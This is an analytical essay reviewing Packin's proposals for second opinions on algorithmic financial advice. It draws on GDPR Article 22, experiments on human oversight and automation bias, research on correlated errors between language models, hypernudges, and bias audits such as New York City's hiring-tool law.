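Packin wants people to get second opinions but doubts that a human reviewer is the best source of one. She starts with the human review that European law already offers and explains why she expects it to fail. She then proposes opinions from other algorithms, prompts for people to seek them, and audits.

### Human review under Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is a standard example. A firm may make such decisions if a contract requires them, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. Where the firm relies on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give her point of view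 and contest the decision. A non-binding recital adds an explanation of the decision to these safeguards.

Packin doubts that human reviewers will correct the machine, partly because they too see algorithms as a superior authority. Her example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. In her account, the crew trusted a computer system that had recorded the airliner as an F-14 fighter, despite evidence that it was wrong. But Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, found that the system had correctly recorded the plane as climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. He suggested that stress and unconscious distortion of the data had played a major role. If so, the crew misread their computer because they expected an attack, and the case is not an example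 of deference to a machine.

Packin also argues that reviewers can't ignore the algorithm's answer once they have seen it. She compares them to jurors told to disregard inadmissible evidence. Research suggests that jurors struggle to do this, and a study she cites found that judges do too. The comparison is imperfect, because jurors have to ignore the evidence while reviewers are meant to examine the algorithm's answer. But it suggests a solution. If the evidence is damaging enough, a judge can declare a mistrial, and a new jury can hear the case without it. A firm could likewise pass a disputed application to someone who hasn't seen the algorithm's decision.

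*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends making reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. It also suggests asking them for written reasons whether they agree or disagree, and checking a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) gives some evidence that seeing recommendations made people more willing to say yes but no better at telling the cases apart. So Packin is right to worry about exposure to recommendations, though firms could reduce it by organising the review differently.

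### A test with bankers and recruiters

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* tested human oversight on 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked them to choose between pairs of applicants for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. About a third of the professionals decided alone, another third got recommendations from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got recommendations from one that took both into account and favoured men and Germans.

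The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women, while those with the discriminatory AI tended to favour men. This supports Packin's doubts about human review, but not her explanation for them. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion and say they did not observe automation bias. People who ignore most of an AI's advice can still pass on its bias, unless they ignore the biased part in particular.

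In follow-up interviews for EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. The study therefore calls for clearer guidelines on when to override an AI. The same conflict could arise under Article 22, where the reviewer works for the firm that made the decision, and Packin does not raise this problem. However, the professionals in the study were choosing with an AI's help, not reviewing a finished decision after a complaint. A reviewer who receives a complaint knows that something may be wrong and may learn facts that the algorithm lacked.

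Other experiments give mixed results. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports on a University of Washington study in which participants choosing job candidates tended to follow a simulated AI's racial bias. The qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had little reason to overrule the AI, which may be why they deferred more than the bankers did. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm. But it also mentions British child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's errors. They may have succeeded because, like Packin's taxi driver, they had information that the software lacked.

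### What the European rules cover

Article 22 of the GDPR has little to do with most of the behaviour Packin studies, because it covers significant decisions about a person, not advice that a consumer chooses to follow. Packin writes that the GDPR "may have missed the mark", but Article 22 was not meant to make investors seek second opinions.

The EU has since extended the right to human intervention. In December 2023 its Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender relies heavily on the score. Member states had to apply Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit from 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated processing to assess whether a borrower can repay, the directive lets the borrower ask for a clear explanation, give her point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

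Directive 2023/2673, on financial services sold at a distance, comes closer to Packin's subject. Member states had to apply it from 19 June 2026. Unless more specific EU rules apply to the product, a firm that uses online tools such as robo-advice or chatbots must let a customer reach a human before she signs a contract, and in justified cases afterwards. This gives a confused customer someone to ask, but that person works for the seller and is unlikely to recommend a competitor.

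### Second opinions from other algorithms

Packin's alternative is to ask another algorithm, which she expects to be fairly cheap and sometimes more impartial than a person who has seen the original answer. Much depends on her condition that the two algorithms use "dissimilar data and assumptions".

Suppose advisers A and B are each wrong in 10 percent of cases, and that when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer. In 1,000 cases, A makes 100 mistakes. If B's errors are independent of A's, B is also wrong in 10 of those 100 cases, and a customer who asks both is warned by their disagreement in the other 90. If B is instead wrong in 60 of the 100, the customer gets a warning in only 40.

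| In 1,000 cases | Independent errors | B errs in 60% of the cases where A does |
|---|---|---|
| A's 100 mistakes that B exposes | 90 | 40 |
| Cases where A and B disagree | 180 | 80 |
| Cases where A and B agree | 820 | 920 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% |

When A and B disagree, each is equally likely to be the one that is right, because B makes as many mistakes alone as A does. Agreement is more useful, but only if the errors are fairly independent. If each adviser's error rate is e, and B errs in a share q of the cases where A does, the share of agreed answers that are wrong is

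eq / (1 − 2e(1 − q)).

Agreement cuts the customer's risk of acting on bad advice from 10 percent to 1.2 percent when errors are independent, but only to 6.5 percent with the correlated errors in the example.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. The 60 percent in the example is instead how often B errs when A does, and the example assumes that B then always repeats A's wrong answer. If B repeated it only 60 percent of the time when both were wrong, B would expose 64 of A's 100 mistakes instead of 40.

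Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. If this holds for financial advice, a second model will catch fewer mistakes as models improve, because the models will make fewer mistakes and share more of those they make.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an even higher figure, 0.77. This is the average correlation between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, when they forecast 568 events. But his method raises the figure because he measured each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Two forecasters who separately give an event a 70 percent chance will both have an error of −0.3 if it happens and 0.7 if it doesn't, so their errors move together even though neither has influenced the other.

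Neither study measured errors in financial advice, and consumers can't easily measure them either. Packin concedes in a footnote that people would need more transparency to know whether two algorithms really differ. Another chatbot is the easiest second opinion to get, but it may be one of the least independent. A retirement calculator that publishes its assumptions, or an adviser who charges a flat fee, is less likely to go wrong in the same cases as the first chatbot.

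### How people use a second opinion

Even an independent opinion helps only if people use it well. Lu and colleagues asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. Participants who also always saw another opinion were less likely to follow the AI, both when it was wrong and when it was right, and their accuracy did not improve. It made little difference whether the researchers attributed the other opinion to a person or to a second AI. The opinions came from crowd workers in both cases, so the experiment did not test how people would handle a real second AI's errors.

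These results allow a rough estimate of when a second opinion is worth showing. In the group whose extra opinions agreed with the AI most often, participants' acceptance of wrong answers fell by about 12 percentage points and their rejection of right answers rose by about 6. If these effects stayed the same for an AI with accuracy a, the change in participants' accuracy would be

12(1 − a) − 6a

percentage points, which is positive only if a is below two-thirds. With an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, participants would become about 4 points less accurate. This fits Vermeule's point that a second opinion is worth less when the first adviser is more accurate. A better second adviser would do less damage, however, since the crowd workers in this group were right only about 72 percent of the time. (They also erred in 60 percent of the cases where the AI did, like adviser B in the example.)

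In another experiment, Lu and colleagues let participants request an extra opinion instead of always showing one, which is closer to what Packin wants. Only 34 percent of one group and 39 percent of another ever asked. Those who asked and got opinions that mostly agreed with the AI accepted its wrong answers 47 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for similar people who had no such option. They did not reject significantly more right answers. The result is encouraging but rests on 31 people.

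Asking several advisers creates pressure to conform. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave participants advice from one, three or five AI models, each right 70 percent of the time. In two of the three tasks, participants made more accurate decisions with three advisers than with one. Five advisers brought no significant improvement over one. In a task about guessing people's incomes, participants who had started with the right answer kept it 21 percent of the time when all three advisers were wrong, but 60 percent of the time when two were wrong and one dissented.

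Agreement also reassures people when it shouldn't. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that assessed each car separately from its photographs and its specifications. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI's overall advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Seeing them agree still made participants more likely to follow the advice, while seeing them disagree had no effect. Someone who asks two similar chatbots the same question may well be falsely reassured in the same way when the answers match.

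### Warnings and hypernudges

Most participants in Lu's request experiment never asked for another opinion, although they could get one with a click. Packin would use nudges to change this kind of behaviour. The simplest is to show users a "second opinion warning" that other algorithms use different data, or process the same data differently, and may reach other conclusions. She also suggests having a person deliver the algorithm's result, in case people question a human more readily than a written message.

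The Joint Research Centre's experiment gives some reason to doubt that warnings work. The researchers told participants that relying on the discriminatory AI might lead them to discriminate, but participants followed that AI as often as the fair one. The experiment is only indirect evidence, because the warning was about bias and did not suggest asking anyone else.

Packin thinks a hypernudge would be more effective. An ordinary nudge is the same for everyone, whereas a hypernudge, in the legal scholar Karen Yeung's sense, uses data about each user and keeps adjusting to that user's behaviour. Packin reasons that sceptical people need less prompting than people who passively accept what an algorithm recommends. She doesn't describe how this would work in practice, but a robo-adviser could record how quickly customers accept its recommendations and whether they open the alternatives. If a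 customer was about to accept a large transfer without reading the details, it could show them a competitor's portfolio. If they ignored that, it could try different wording next time.

Using hypernudges to make people think for themselves is odd, because hypernudges steer people covertly. Packin quotes a description of them as "continuously and invisibly updating the choices a user sees". A customer who checks her adviser because software picked the moment when she was most suggestible has, in a sense, followed another algorithm. The software also needs a profile of how credulous each customer is, which would be valuable to anyone who wanted to sell her a bad investment. And a firm that earns fees on its customers' savings has no incentive to send them elsewhere. It could write a notice that nobody reads, or point customers to another service it owns.

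Packin could reply that every interface steers people, since a large "accept" button already pushes customers to accept. A prompt could be open about its purpose and tell the customer that she is about to move 60 percent of her savings without looking at an alternative. She could still dismiss the prompt, and the firm would need only the transaction data it already has. Regulators could require the prompt and choose who supplies the comparison, much as the CFPB did when it put its own mortgage-rate tool online.

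This is a good defence of prompts, but it leaves little need for hypernudging. If every customer moving more than a quarter of her savings had to see a comparison, the rule would reach credulous customers without profiling anyone. It would annoy some sceptics, but that seems a minor drawback.

Scepticism may also be the wrong thing to target. In Lu's request experiment, people who never asked for another opinion were, on average, better educated and more knowledgeable about programming than those who did. Prompting people when the advice is doubtful would make more sense. Mishra and colleagues propose showing an AI's separate assessments only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means. A robo-adviser could similarly run another firm's algorithm in the background and alert the customer only if the two algorithms gave different advice. In the worked example, she would see an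 alert in 8 to 18 percent of cases. Because she would not be told when the algorithms agreed, a mistake they shared would never falsely reassure her.

### Audits and bounties

Packin also wants outsiders to audit algorithms, which she thinks they can do without exposing a firm's trade secrets. She suggests crowd-sourcing these audits through bug bounties, which technology companies pay to people who find security flaws in their products. Bounty hunters could test a robo-adviser without seeing its code by submitting profiles of invented customers who differ only in age or postcode and comparing the recommendations.

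Packin's examples show that testing can find faults, but not that bounties do. Amazon found through its own tests that a recruiting algorithm discriminated against women. The Civil Aviation Authority, a British regulator, investigated airlines whose seating algorithm separated families unless they paid to sit together. Security flaws also suit bounties because it is easy to verify whether an intruder can get in, whereas whether a portfolio is too risky for a 60-year-old is a matter of judgement. Packin acknowledges that audits have no standard protocol. She also cites Deven Desai and Joshua Kroll's warning that audits may create "the illusion of clarity", but doesn't answer it.

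An audit tests a system across many cases, while a second opinion tests its advice in one. An auditor might find that a robo-adviser gives unsuitable advice to 5 percent of customers over 60, but a particular customer still wouldn't know whether she was one of them. She could compare two portfolios and never discover that the software steers women towards more expensive funds. Audits also protect people who never check the advice they get. Auditors could help consumers choose a useful second opinion by running the same cases through two advisers and publishing how often both fail on the same case.

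Packin's call to show users the data and assumptions behind a result would help with the individual case. She admits that this is difficult with machine learning, but it is much easier for a robo-adviser that relies on a questionnaire. A customer who sees that her result is based on her retiring at 67 and leaves out her mortgage can correct those details without understanding the model. This may be the most practical of Packin's remedies, and it doesn't require a second adviser.

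New York City's experience shows how an audit requirement can fail. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a law requiring employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent bias audit and publish a summary. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024), they found only 18 audit reports. Employers without a report had not necessarily broken the law, because it applies only if the software plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge that for themselves. Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. It is easy to verify that a report is missing, so a bounty for identifying missing reports might have worked fairly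 well.
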